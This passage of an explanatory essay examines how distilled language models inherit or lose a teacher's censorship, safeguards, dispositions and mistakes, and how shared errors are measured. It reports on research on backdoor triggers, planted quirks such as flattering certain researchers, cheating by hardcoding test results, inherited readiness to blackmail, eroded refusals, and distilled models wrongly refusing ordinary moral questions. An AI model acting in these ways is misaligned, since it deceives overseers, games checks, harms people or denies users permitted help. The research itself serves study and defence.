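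Another possibility is that the student picks up a whole character from the teacher's outputs. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of writer. Fine-tuning then narrows down which of them it imitates, and the student also takes on that character's other habits, including ones that never appeared in the fine-tuning data. In the simplest version, the student comes to identify as Gemini and behaves like the Gemini described in its training data. The Google DeepMind results are evidence against this version, because a student that had adopted Gemini's identity should have shown all three traits together.

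Conmy tested the same idea by removing every training answer that mentioned Google, Gemma, DeepMind or a few related names. He confirmed that this changed whether the student identified itself as Gemma, but the student showed as much distress as before. The base version of Qwen3.5 came out shortly before the paper that documented Gemma's distress, so its training data is unlikely to have included that paper, although people had made similar remarks about Google's models earlier.

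In a subtler version, the student might infer an unnamed character, such as the sort of assistant that goes along with a story or sides with a government over its critics. This is hard to distinguish from the most mundane explanation, that the filter missed mild examples and the student generalised from them. Under both explanations, a trait should grow steadily as the share of the teacher's answers rises. Deletion should also fail and replacement succeed, since r in the formula above can come from either source.

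Conmy's results with a stricter filter suggest that a slightly more sensitive judge would not catch everything, and some hints could be too weak for any judge to detect. In the censorship experiment, the classifier found almost nothing about China to remove, so any hints of that trait would have to be in answers about other subjects. Conmy mentions early follow-up work by other researchers that points to answers about politics in general. If that is right, the filter covered too narrow a topic. This explanation would also fit the faint leanings that Jürß and Liò found in their filtered datasets.

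Better tools could eventually find and remove mild examples of a disposition. But if a student infers a character from the style of thousands of harmless answers, there may be nothing in particular to delete. Replacing answers helps in both cases, and developers can do it without knowing which explanation is right.

### A finance model that stayed uncensored

An experiment by CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds models for banks and other regulated firms, seems to contradict Conmy's result on censorship. CTGT distilled the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash into OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, using finance problems. It then asked 152 pairs of questions, each matching a subject about China with a comparable one elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor. Four models from different companies judged the answers, and their scores agreed closely with human raters' scores.

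In the Hacker News post *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, the company's founder, Cyril Gorlla, reports that DeepSeek's treatment of the two halves of the core political pairs differed by 45 points on a 100-point scale. Every student stayed within one point of the GPT-OSS model it started from.

The experiment shows that the student models didn't acquire any of DeepSeek's censorship. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* misleadingly presents this as the removal of censorship. The students' weights came from OpenAI, so they had no DeepSeek censorship to remove. Semafor notes that the experiment covers only one pair of models and doesn't establish why the censorship didn't pass to the students.

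Conmy's student denied a third of the facts, even though its training data contained almost nothing about China. So it can't be the whole answer to say, as several commenters on Hacker News did, that finance problems could hardly teach a model to censor because the data contained nothing sensitive about China. However, Conmy's prompts covered a wide range of subjects, which give a teacher many more chances to show its general attitudes than pricing options does.

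Conmy also used more than a hundred times as many training examples as CTGT, whose training sets held 176 examples for on-policy distillation and 181 answers for SFT, according to a passage of its article that one commenter quoted. CTGT describes an on-policy method that minimises reverse KL. In the experiments with planted mistakes, this kind of method was slow to teach a student something it almost never did already. GPT-OSS was a finished assistant with settled ways of answering political questions, while Conmy's Llama was a small base model with hardly any.

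CTGT's setting is realistic for a bank that wants a cheap specialist model, and its result is reassuring for that use. It is much weaker evidence about a laboratory that builds a general assistant by fine-tuning its own base model on hundreds of thousands of a rival's answers. CTGT plans to repeat the test with a Chinese teacher and a Qwen student. The new result may be hard to interpret if, as Conmy found for Qwen3.5-9B, the student is already somewhat censored before distillation.

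### Broad habits and rare ones

Two preprints from October 2026 help to explain why some dispositions pass more readily than others. *Imprinting* (2026) distilled academic skills from harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers. The students improved on the academic questions, and their safety decisions also shifted towards their teacher's. This shift was consistent across all three students of a Qwen3 32B teacher. With a Mistral teacher, it was weaker and varied by student. The disposition also passed through on-policy distillation.

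*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) studied a much narrower disposition, a backdoor that makes a model refuse when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. The teachers refused almost every time the trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behavior, while students trained on the teachers' output probabilities could inherit substantially more.

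The formula for deleted examples gives the same answer. If the trigger hardly ever occurs in the training prompts, n is close to zero, and if the teacher otherwise behaves normally, r is too. A general readiness to accept harm affects many of a teacher's answers, so r is larger. This is partly good news for followers, because a secret behaviour triggered by a rare phrase is unlikely to appear in purchased transcripts. The dispositions most likely to pass are those a teacher shows slightly in almost everything it writes, which are also the hardest to filter.

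A student model may inherit a broader or vaguer version of its teacher's disposition. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes students of models with planted quirks. One teacher gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When questioned, its students frequently confessed to being positive towards AI safety researchers in general. Another teacher cheated at programming by writing the expected test results into its code, and its student tended to confess to a vaguer habit of presenting solutions to difficult problems with confidence. A model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong, so these confessions don't prove that the behaviour itself changed in this way. If it did, an auditor who looked for the teacher's exact quirk could miss the student's version.

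Among released models, the clearest case of inheritance from Claude concerns ways of working. SWE-agent-LM-32B learned to repair software through supervised fine-tuning on recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet doing the same task. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared 284 of Claude's attempts at a set of real programming problems with 498 of the student's. The student used Claude's full range of actions but relied more heavily on a few of them. Its sequences of tool use overlapped slightly more with Claude's when it succeeded (0.204) than when it failed (0.193), but that difference is too small to show that imitating Claude helped. A student may also pick up a teacher's way of searching through files without picking up its honesty or its willingness to refuse.

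## What keeps a distilled follower different from its teacher?

A student model can differ from its teacher because it starts from its own weights, its developer chooses what to ask the teacher, and its training usually continues after distillation. Some differences are useful, because the student gets right what the teacher gets wrong. Others affect only how the student writes, and some make the student worse.

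### The follower's own pretraining

A follower relies mostly on its pretraining for subjects that the teacher's answers don't cover. If a laboratory trains a model only on Claude's answers to programming questions, the model's errors about medieval history probably won't come from Claude.

Pretraining also affects how much a student gains from the answers it sees. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired various teachers and students and found no simple rule for which pairs would work. Qwen-2.5-3B often learned poorly from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, and teachers with 235 and 671 billion weights often did worse than the much smaller QwQ-32B. Whether a disposition transfers can also depend on the pairing. Gemma's readiness to blackmail passed to Nemotron but not to Qwen. Style seems to depend less on the base model, since small students of one teacher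 shared its sentence patterns despite having different bases.

Separate pretraining may still make models less varied than expected, because two laboratories that use much the same web pages could produce models with many of the same gaps.

### The prompts, and what happens to safeguards

The developer's prompts determine which parts of the teacher's behaviour appear in the training data, and safeguards are the clearest example. Anthropic claims that illicit distillation can spread dangerous abilities "with many protections stripped out entirely". This is plausible for the campaigns it describes, because the teacher rarely refuses requests for coding help, so the training data would contain few refusals.

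*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest measurements of distilled models. It compares four models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 with ordinary Qwen and Llama assistants.

| Test | Ordinary assistants | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled safely | 80% | 20% |
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Toxicity score, told to avoid toxic content | 13.5% | 13.8% |
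| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Stereotyped answers, instructions that encourage bias in general | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Personal data leaked, after three examples of leaking it | 96.5% | 49.7% |
| Personal data leaked, after three examples of refusing | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Refusals to judge short everyday moral questions | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Refusals of questions about events after the training data ends | 24.5% | 8.2% |

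The distilled models handled harmful requests much less safely but protected personal data better, so their safeguards don't seem to have been "stripped out entirely". They also wrongly declined a third of ordinary moral questions and answered more questions about events they couldn't know about.

Kini and colleagues give no scores for R1, so the comparison can't show what happened to R1's own safeguards. If R1 stereotypes people, its students may have learned to do so from it; otherwise, they picked it up elsewhere. The students also weren't always built from the ordinary assistants they were compared with. DeepSeek built its 7-billion-weight student on a mathematics model, so that student may never have had the safeguards it appears to have lost.

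*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) tested the same students before and after distillation. Each student was a finished assistant that already refused most harmful requests. It learned from a larger assistant in its own family, on about 15,000 harmless instructions. On one benchmark of harmful requests, the Gemma student complied with 16% before distillation and 51% after. On another, Llama's compliance rose from 12% to 40% and Qwen's from 18% to 31%.

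The teachers were not the main cause in every family. When the researchers fine-tuned the students on the dataset's own reference answers, with no teacher, compliance on the same tests reached 53% for Gemma and 32% for Qwen. Only Llama complied clearly less often without a teacher, at 23%. So a follower can lose refusals it already had simply from further training on harmless material.

The loss also depended on formatting. Assistants normally receive a conversation with special markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Leaving these markers out of the training text held Gemma's compliance to 19% and Qwen's to 18%, although Llama's still reached 30%. But without the markers, the students' ability to follow instructions improved only a sixth to a half as much as usual.

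In Budathoki and colleagues' results, Gemma's compliance was 18% when only the student had the markers, 17% when only the teacher did, and 51% when both did. They attribute this mainly to the format of the student's training text, but it looks more like a combined effect.

A developer who wants a student to have safeguards can deliberately distill them from a teacher. In *SafeSteer* (2026), researchers steered a teacher into refusing almost everything, including nearly all of 805 harmless requests, and used on-policy distillation to pass its refusals to students. The students became safer without picking up the habit of refusing harmless requests. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that students' safety varied with the teacher, and that a larger or more capable teacher did not always produce a safer student.

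Training on a teacher's refusals can also make students less safe, as *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found using refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks got past o1-mini 3.1% of the time, and the researchers suspect that distillation magnified this weakness. The safety erosion that Budathoki and colleagues found with harmless data explains the result at least as well, since it requires no flaw in the teacher.

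Anthropic's claim therefore reasonably describes what happens by default when a lab collects coding answers. But none of these experiments tested a follower of Claude, and a lab that wants safeguards can add its own.

### Can a follower lose the protections and keep the blind spots?

A model's safeguards appear on rare requests that a distiller has little reason to send, while its blind spots may appear in everyday work. Suppose that a teacher often writes code that passes what users type into a web form to a database without checking it. A laboratory that collects a million of its programming answers would get thousands of examples of this mistake and very few refusals. A filter for correct answers would keep the flawed code if it runs and passes its tests. The student could then learn to write the same insecure code without learning to refuse requests for malware.

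To show that this had happened, researchers would need to compare the student with its teacher, its starting model, and a control made by training the same starting model on another teacher's answers to the same prompts. For example, the teacher might refuse 95 of 100 harmful requests, the starting model 80 and the student 40. On 200 questions that the teacher gets wrong, the student might give the same wrong answer to 90 and the control to 50. The student would then have lost protections and taken on about 40 more of the teacher's mistakes than the control did.

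The control is necessary because unrelated models share mistakes too. Kini and colleagues lack the teacher's scores, and Budathoki and colleagues measured refusals but not shared mistakes.

Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, start from the premise that distillation can weaken truthfulness and ethics even when a student performs its main task well. They suggest that distillation data contains few examples of either, and that a small student favours the most common patterns. But they report no scores for the teachers, so their results don't measure how much the students lost. For example, one of their test questions is where fortune cookies come from, and the wrong answer is China. A student that gives this answer may have lost a fact its teacher got right, or may have learned the mistake from its teacher.

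Such faults can be partly repaired without the original training data. Researchers trained small GPT-2 and Qwen students on pairs of better and worse answers, while limiting how much the models could change on other text. The students' preference for the better answers improved by up to 8.55%, and their ability to predict ordinary text worsened by at most 1.56%. The first figure is a relative change in a preference score, not the share of wrong answers that became right.

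### Several teachers instead of one

If a developer uses several teachers, their errors can partly cancel. In the house-price example, suppose that teacher k supplies a share wₖ of the targets and adds an error bₖ to the true price f. Training then minimises

Σ wₖ(s − f − bₖ)²

which is smallest at s = f + Σ wₖbₖ. Three equally used teachers with errors of +10, +4 and −8 leave the student only 2 too high. Three teachers that are all 10 too high leave it 10 too high, so the benefit depends on teachers that make different mistakes. With words instead of prices, a student will usually follow the majority. If two of three teachers name Sydney as the capital of Australia, so will the student.

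Different teachers also pass on different skills. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compares students with under a billion weights, trained to summarise and classify text. The student of a reasoning model scored 75.1 on summaries, while that of an ordinary model of the same size scored 56.9, about the same as with no distillation. A third student, which learned from a larger system and some synthetic data, was the best of the three at classification.

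More teachers don't always make a better student, however. *Exploring Knowledge Purification in Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) found that accuracy eventually fell as researchers added teachers. The students, small models from Google's FLAN-T5 family, learned from correct answers to multiple-choice questions together with the teachers' explanations. These are the results for the largest student, with training times for one of the four datasets:

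| What the student learned from | Average accuracy | Hours of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 63.2% | 0.7 |
| Also explanations from the best single teacher for each dataset | 62.8% | 1.1 |
| Also explanations from all four teachers | 62.5% | 2.6 |
| Also one explanation merged from all four by a larger model | 63.0% | 6.7 |
| Also one teacher's explanation, chosen for each question by a router | 67.2% | 1.8 |

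The researchers blame the loss from using four teachers instead of one on conflicts between the teachers' explanations. But two of the four teachers answered only about half the questions correctly, so bad explanations may have done as much harm as conflicting ones. The loss was also small, and the smallest student gained 0.9 points.

The router, a small program that predicts which teacher suits a question, worked much better than using every teacher's output. *Merge-of-Thought Distillation* (2025) instead trains a separate copy of the student on each teacher's solutions, merges the copies' weights, and repeats the process. On competition mathematics, this beat training on either the best single teacher's solutions or all the solutions pooled together.

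Using several teachers can also produce unwanted behaviour. In *Behavior Leverage Imbalance* (2026), a student of several teachers called software tools unnecessarily in 13.7% of cases, and a change to the training method reduced this to 9.0%. These experiments measured ability and did not test whether students of several teachers share fewer mistakes with each one. A student could become more accurate and still make the mistakes that all its teachers have in common.

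### The follower's own reinforcement learning

Lambert expects RL to make followers more independent, but RL starts from the distilled student and tends to keep the model close to it. *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, found that among the many ways to solve a new task, RL favours those that change the model's probabilities least. SFT can change them much more.

Suppose that a distilled student solves a type of problem by its teacher's method 60% of the time and by another correct method 20% of the time, and gets the other 20% wrong. The smallest change that removes every wrong answer, measured by the KL divergence from the starting model, keeps the two correct methods in the same proportion. The student then uses the teacher's method 75% of the time and the other method 25%, so it still prefers the teacher's method. Using only the other method would be just as accurate, but the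 KL divergence would be about 1.61 instead of 0.22.

Rajani, Gema and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Scalpel vs. Hammer* after applying both methods to the same mathematics problems. RL mainly strengthened abilities the model already had, while SFT replaced them. This would help explain why R1's sentence patterns remained in its descendants after reward-based training.

RL can also change dispositions by accident. In tests by Kini and colleagues, models with RL-based reasoning training gave stereotyped answers 14.4% of the time under neutral instructions, more than either group in the table above. But the groups contain models of different sizes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL. Although RL tends to keep a model close to its starting point, a laboratory that spends most of its computing power on RL could still move its model far from the teacher.

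### Rules set by a company or a government

A developer can also train a follower to obey rules that the teacher doesn't have, or put a filter around the follower. These measures mainly change its dispositions. For example, training on a few hundred honest answers about China removed most of the censorship from Conmy's student. Censored models often still have the suppressed knowledge, so such rules do little to make a follower's knowledge differ from its teacher's.

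If several Chinese laboratories must avoid the same subjects, censorship may also make their models less like Claude and more like each other.

### When difference is only damage

Suppose a teacher answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. One student also gets 80 right, including 10 that the teacher missed. Another gets 60 right, all of them among the teacher's 80. Both students differ from the teacher on 20 questions, but only the first can correct any of the teacher's mistakes.

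Distillation can weaken some of a student's abilities while leaving others mostly intact. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes experiments that trained models on other models' answers to general chat prompts. Scores for following instructions and for multiple-choice knowledge mostly held up, but some students became much worse at difficult mathematics. Qwen students declined in this way even when the answers came from stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Removing the mathematics problems from the chat data made no difference.

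The researchers tentatively conclude that the student adopts a style of reasoning it doesn't use well. Their best evidence is that a small amount of training on the student's own earlier chat answers usually restored most of its ability, even though those answers were unrelated to the tests. Training on lists of numbers from another model, which shouldn't affect reasoning style, also did much less harm. But a Llama model with 70 billion weights remained partly impaired after full retraining, and RL didn't consistently restore ability.

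Teaching safety can have the same side effect. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), two small models from different families learned from each other's safety data and lost some reasoning ability. The loss can be large when the teacher is weak. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, a 14-billion-weight Qwen model lost about half of its general usefulness after learning safety from the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-weight model.

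### What a developer can do, and what it costs

A developer who wants a cheap model that differs from its teacher can start with a downloadable base model that isn't closely related to the teacher. This avoids the cost of pretraining, but the student may learn less well from a more distant teacher. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* found that teachers from distant model families often gave worse results.

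The developer can then divide the prompts among several teachers. In the FLAN-T5 experiment, this took 1.8 hours of chip time, compared with 1.1 for one teacher, and produced a more accurate student. The developer would also have to pay for access to each teacher, and using several would give little protection if they make the same mistakes. Having a different model answer selected prompts is even cheaper, but it only works for traits the developer already suspects.

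The developer can limit the damage from another model's style by mixing some of the student's own earlier answers into the training data. This requires few extra resources, but nobody has shown whether the student then keeps the teacher's useful knowledge while losing its mistakes. A smaller learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights less, also helps. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that it substantially reduces the loss of general ability during specialised training. A smaller rate may also preserve more of the student's original safeguards, but that needs testing.

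RL on tasks with reliable checks is the most direct way to remove a teacher's errors in those tasks, but it probably takes the most chip time. In the Qwen3 comparison, it took about ten times as much as on-policy distillation. It also needs tasks that a program or a person can score, so it can't be used in many of the subjects where inherited errors are hardest to notice.

Safeguards need separate work after the other training. The student can write its own safety examples, as in *ThinkSafe*, so that it doesn't have to learn from another model's unfamiliar style. Shubham and colleagues' repair method needs only a small set of paired answers, but they have tried it only on models with up to 1.2 billion weights.

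Finally, to check whether the student is distinct from its teacher, the developer has to train a control student on another teacher's answers, which roughly doubles the cost of distillation. This can be cheap for a small model, as it was in Conmy's experiments, but for a large general assistant it could cost as much as distillation saved.

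## Do distilled followers fail together more than unrelated models?

Two models' failures are correlated when they fail on the same inputs more often than their separate failure rates would predict by chance. Models from separate companies already share many of their mistakes, so the question is how much distillation adds to this overlap.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on about 64 questions and both wrong on about 4. If they choose the same wrong answer on half of those 4, they agree on about 66 questions, mostly because both are good at the test.

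Looking only at the questions that both models get wrong removes this problem, but two models can still give the same wrong answer without either having learned it from the other. Almost all models are prone to certain mistakes, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for both problems. They have each model answer every question five times and compare each answer from one model with each answer from the other. Their agreement rate A is the number of comparisons in which both models give the same wrong answer, divided by the number in which at least one model is wrong. The rate they would expect by chance is

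E = h · p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates and h is how often two wrong answers from other models coincide. The corrected score is

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

which is 0 when the two models agree no more than chance predicts and 1 when they always fail together with the same answer.

For the two models that are each wrong on 20 of 100 questions, E is 0.5 × 0.04/0.36, or about 0.06, if other models' wrong answers coincide half the time. If the two models are actually both wrong on 10 questions, at least one is wrong on 30. When they give the same wrong answer to 8 of those 10 shared misses, A is 8/30, or about 0.27, and κ is about 0.22.

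This formula accounts for tempting answers but not for hard questions. Suppose that 20 of the 100 questions are hard, and that each model gets 80% of those wrong but only 5% of the rest. Each model still makes 20 mistakes. If their mistakes are otherwise independent, both models would be wrong on about 13 questions and give the same wrong answer to 6 or 7 of those, which makes κ about 0.20. Nearly all of the 0.22 could come from a few questions that are hard for all models.

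*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for difficulty by estimating how likely each model is to fail a question from how many other models fail it. It then looks for joint failures beyond what those estimates predict, giving more weight to easy questions, where a joint failure is more surprising. A separate score measures whether the two models choose the same wrong option more often than its general appeal would explain. In the example, the models failed together on 10 questions, fewer than the 13 predicted from difficulty alone, so they have no excess of joint failures. But they gave the same wrong answer on 8 of those 10, when 5 would be expected, so they may still share particular misconceptions.

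### How much do models from different companies share?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* is the largest survey, covering two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Hugging Face's and Stanford's Helm. The researchers measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong, and used a regression to estimate what raised that rate.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
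|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models chose wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |
| Added if both come from the same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added if both have the same architecture | 7.6 points | no data |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

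Agreement between an average pair of models is 27 to 30 points above the random level, far more than a shared company or architecture adds. Some of that excess must come from tempting wrong answers, whose effect a random baseline doesn't include. If a shared teacher had as much effect as a shared architecture, it would still account for only a small part of the agreement between two followers. The company effect may include some distillation, since companies often distil their own large models into smaller ones.

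A few pairs of models were nearly identical in their wrong answers. Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, and Google's text-unicorn gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, about 22% of all the questions. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two. Bruckner later found that a newer Palmyra model answers very much like one of Alibaba's. Such close agreement looks more like shared weights than distillation, because students trained on a teacher's answers usually still make many mistakes of their own.

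The models in this survey date from about 2024 or earlier, before most of the distillation that American companies now allege. Newer studies still find shared failures across companies. Kuai and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,000 biology and psychology questions and found statistically significant links among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and strong links within families such as Llama. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model's errors were more similar to those of its main judge, a Qwen model, than a smaller Qwen model's errors were. The researchers had expected a checker from another family to share fewer errors with the judge.

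One exception is *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. But it used just 62 questions and measured how far each answer departed from a standard of fidelity, not whether the answer was right.

### Why better models share more of their mistakes

Agreement on wrong answers rises with accuracy, even among models from different companies. This could mean that models converge as they improve. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) finds that more capable models also behave more alike when they act as financial agents. It suggests overlapping training data or training towards answers people prefer as possible causes, but tests neither. Distillation from the same few teachers could also be a cause.

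There is also a simpler possibility, which requires no convergence at all. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a theoretical paper about markets for expert services, divides a model's error rate into a common part and a part of its own:

error rate = c + (1 − c)u

Here c is the chance of a mistake that all models make, and u is the chance that a model makes one of its own on the remaining questions. If c is 5%, a weak model with u at 20% has an error rate of 24%, and shared mistakes make up about a fifth of its errors. A stronger model with u at 5% has an error rate just under 10%, and shared mistakes make up about half of its errors, because it makes the same shared mistakes but fewer of its own. *Three Ceilings* assumes that progress removes individual errors faster than shared ones, and cites the leaderboard survey as evidence.

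This makes it risky to compare a follower before and after distillation. The follower usually becomes more accurate, so a larger share of its remaining mistakes will be ones that other models also make. Its errors could look more like its teacher's even if it learned none of them from the teacher.

### When one model marks another's work

Shared mistakes distort results when one model grades another. Suppose a judge is right on 90 of 100 questions and grades a weaker model by comparing its answers with the judge's own. The weaker model is right on 70 questions. On the 10 questions the judge gets wrong, the weaker model gives the same wrong answer 6 times, a different wrong answer twice and the right answer twice. The judge therefore marks 74 answers as correct, including 6 wrong answers that match its own mistakes.

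Throughout the leaderboard survey, judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge can't give credit for a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself.

Kuai and colleagues found a related pattern in three models that judged other models' answers. The more failures a judge shared with a model on biology and psychology questions, the less reliable the judge was when it approved that model's answers to law and business questions. The rank correlation was about 0.5 for both of their measures, and about 0.45 when the judges graded mathematics. This suggests that shared failure carries over from one subject to another, although three judges is a small sample.

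The survey also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Shared error is not the only explanation, because good judges would also agree that some applicants don't suit the job.

### Forecasts and rough estimates

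In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, according to earlier research that Spiro cites. He concludes that the three models function as "a single oracle with noise".

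The correlations can't support that conclusion, because every forecaster's error on a question depends on the same outcome. Suppose that half the events happen, and that two forecasters who know nothing about them guess independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The variance of the outcome is 0.25 and that of each forecaster's guesses is 0.04, so their errors still correlate at 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, which is higher than any of Spiro's figures.

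Spiro's models may well share biases. All three overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 points on average. But cautious forecasters who stay close to 50% would show the same bias if most of the events didn't happen. A better test would compare the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem better. It tested 15 small models on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. The models' average errors correlated at 0.83. A few extreme quantities inflated this figure, and measures less sensitive to them gave correlations of 0.64 to 0.67. The errors might also correlate because the models all guess too low for very large quantities, just as forecasters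 might all stay close to 50%. After the researchers removed that trend, the correlation was still between 0.60 and 0.69. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of the correlation. Errors were not noticeably more similar within model families than between them, so most of the shared error seems to be common to all the models tested.

### Models that write alike fail alike

Tieman and Markou looked for differences between models that might predict whether they fail together. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6. They then compared the answers using a program that compresses text by reusing earlier patterns. If two answers take up little more space compressed together than one does alone, they share many patterns. They also compressed scrambled copies of the answers and removed any similarity those copies could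 account for, so that the measure depended mainly on the order of the text rather than on which characters it contained.

They separately tested the models on ten benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, science and common misconceptions. Pairs whose writing shared fewer patterns had fewer failures in common. After allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation averaged −0.22. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, and the uncertainty range excluded zero on four. Average κ was 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 among those that wrote least alike. When the researchers sorted pairs by similarity of meaning instead, κ barely changed, going from 0.141 to 0.139.

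Tieman and Markou didn't analyse their models by which had trained on whose outputs, but distillation might explain part of their result. Jang and colleagues found that students of DeepSeek-R1 keep its sentence patterns through later training. If students generally write like their teachers, and models with similar writing tend to fail together, then distillation could lead to shared failures. But two models could also write alike because they come from the same company or learned from the same web pages, and either of those could also make them fail together.

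### Three sources of a follower's mistakes

*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) divides a student's error into the teacher's own error and the student's failure to imitate the teacher. Combining this with the division into common and individual mistakes gives three parts. For a question with a numerical answer, they can be written as

teacher's error = c + t

student's error = c + λt + s

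where c is the error that nearly all models make, t is the teacher's own addition, λ is the share of t that the student takes over, and s is the student's own addition. In the house-price calculation, λ was 1 − a, the share of the teacher's answers that the developer left uncorrected.

If the three parts are unrelated to one another, and c and t vary across questions with variances C and T, the covariance between two models' errors is

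two followers of the same teacher: C + λ²T

two models with no teacher in common: C

Suppose two followers' errors each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The whole 0.6 could come from errors that unrelated models also make, or 0.35 could come from those common errors and 0.25 from the teacher. The correlation between the two followers would be the same in both cases. A third model that had the common errors but had never learned from the teacher would distinguish them, because its errors would correlate with the followers' at 0.6 in the first case and 0.35 in the second.

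Surveys of released models can't reliably supply such a third model. Many developers don't disclose their teachers, so a model that seems independent may have learned from the same teacher. Followers of one teacher may also share other things, such as a release date, web training data or a base model. And if a teacher's answers spread across the web, some of its mistakes will reach models whose developers never queried it and become part of c.

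Corrections for chance agreement can subtract part of the effect of distillation. Suppose that half the models in a survey learned the same wrong answer from one popular teacher. Tieman and Markou's formula would treat it as an answer that models in general tend to give, and Kuai and colleagues' method would treat the question as harder than it is. Both would subtract the most when a mistake had spread to the most followers.

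Kuai and colleagues found more significant links among proprietary models than between proprietary and open ones, a hint that distillation isn't the main source of shared failure. If open followers had copied many mistakes from proprietary teachers, one might expect the reverse. But the open models they tested included old ones such as Qwen 1.5, while Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba concerns Qwen 3.5 to 3.7. The researchers say their method can't identify causes and leave controlled studies of distillation to future work.

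Some of the common error probably comes from people. Across five subjects, Spiro found a correlation of 0.87 between how over-optimistic the models were and how over-optimistic human forecasters had been before ChatGPT came out. He suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. Five subjects provide only weak evidence, but his explanation would account for how companies that never copied each other could produce models with the same bias.

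### An experiment that would isolate distillation

Researchers could separate the shared failures that come from a teacher from those common to models in general by choosing the teachers themselves. They would pick two base models and two teachers of about equal accuracy, then use the same prompts to train one student for each of the four combinations of base model and teacher. They would then test all four students on new questions with known answers.

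Students A1 and B1 have the same teacher, as do A2 and B2. A1 and B2 have different teachers, as do A2 and B1. All four pairs combine base A with base B and use the same prompts, so common mistakes should affect them about equally. Any extra agreement between students of the same teacher must then come from the teacher.

Suppose that κ is 0.18 between the two base models before distillation, 0.22 between students of different teachers and 0.30 between students of the same teacher. Distillation then raises κ by 0.04 even when the teachers differ, perhaps because the students became more accurate. Sharing a teacher adds another 0.08. A real experiment would need more than two teachers, since any two might happen to be unusually similar or different.

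The researchers should also sample several answers to each question, because a student can inherit a mistake it makes only occasionally. In another test of planted mistakes, Li and colleagues used a teacher that left out the last item in 2.25% of its lists. Students trained with forward KL still made the same mistake about two thirds as often as the teacher.

No public study appears to have run the whole experiment on general language models and compared their errors, but much of the necessary work has been done for other purposes. The Google DeepMind team's four Gemini students differ only in the answers they learned from, so giving them a test with known answers would show whether each repeats its own teacher's mistakes. Jang and colleagues' controlled students are even closer to the full design, but the researchers compared the students' grammar rather than their errors.

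### The nearest results

The closest match in design comes from particle physics. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, studied models that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. The models decide whether a jet came from a top quark or a lighter particle. The researchers distilled each of six teachers into each of five small students, using the same training settings for all 30 combinations, and also trained each student without a teacher.

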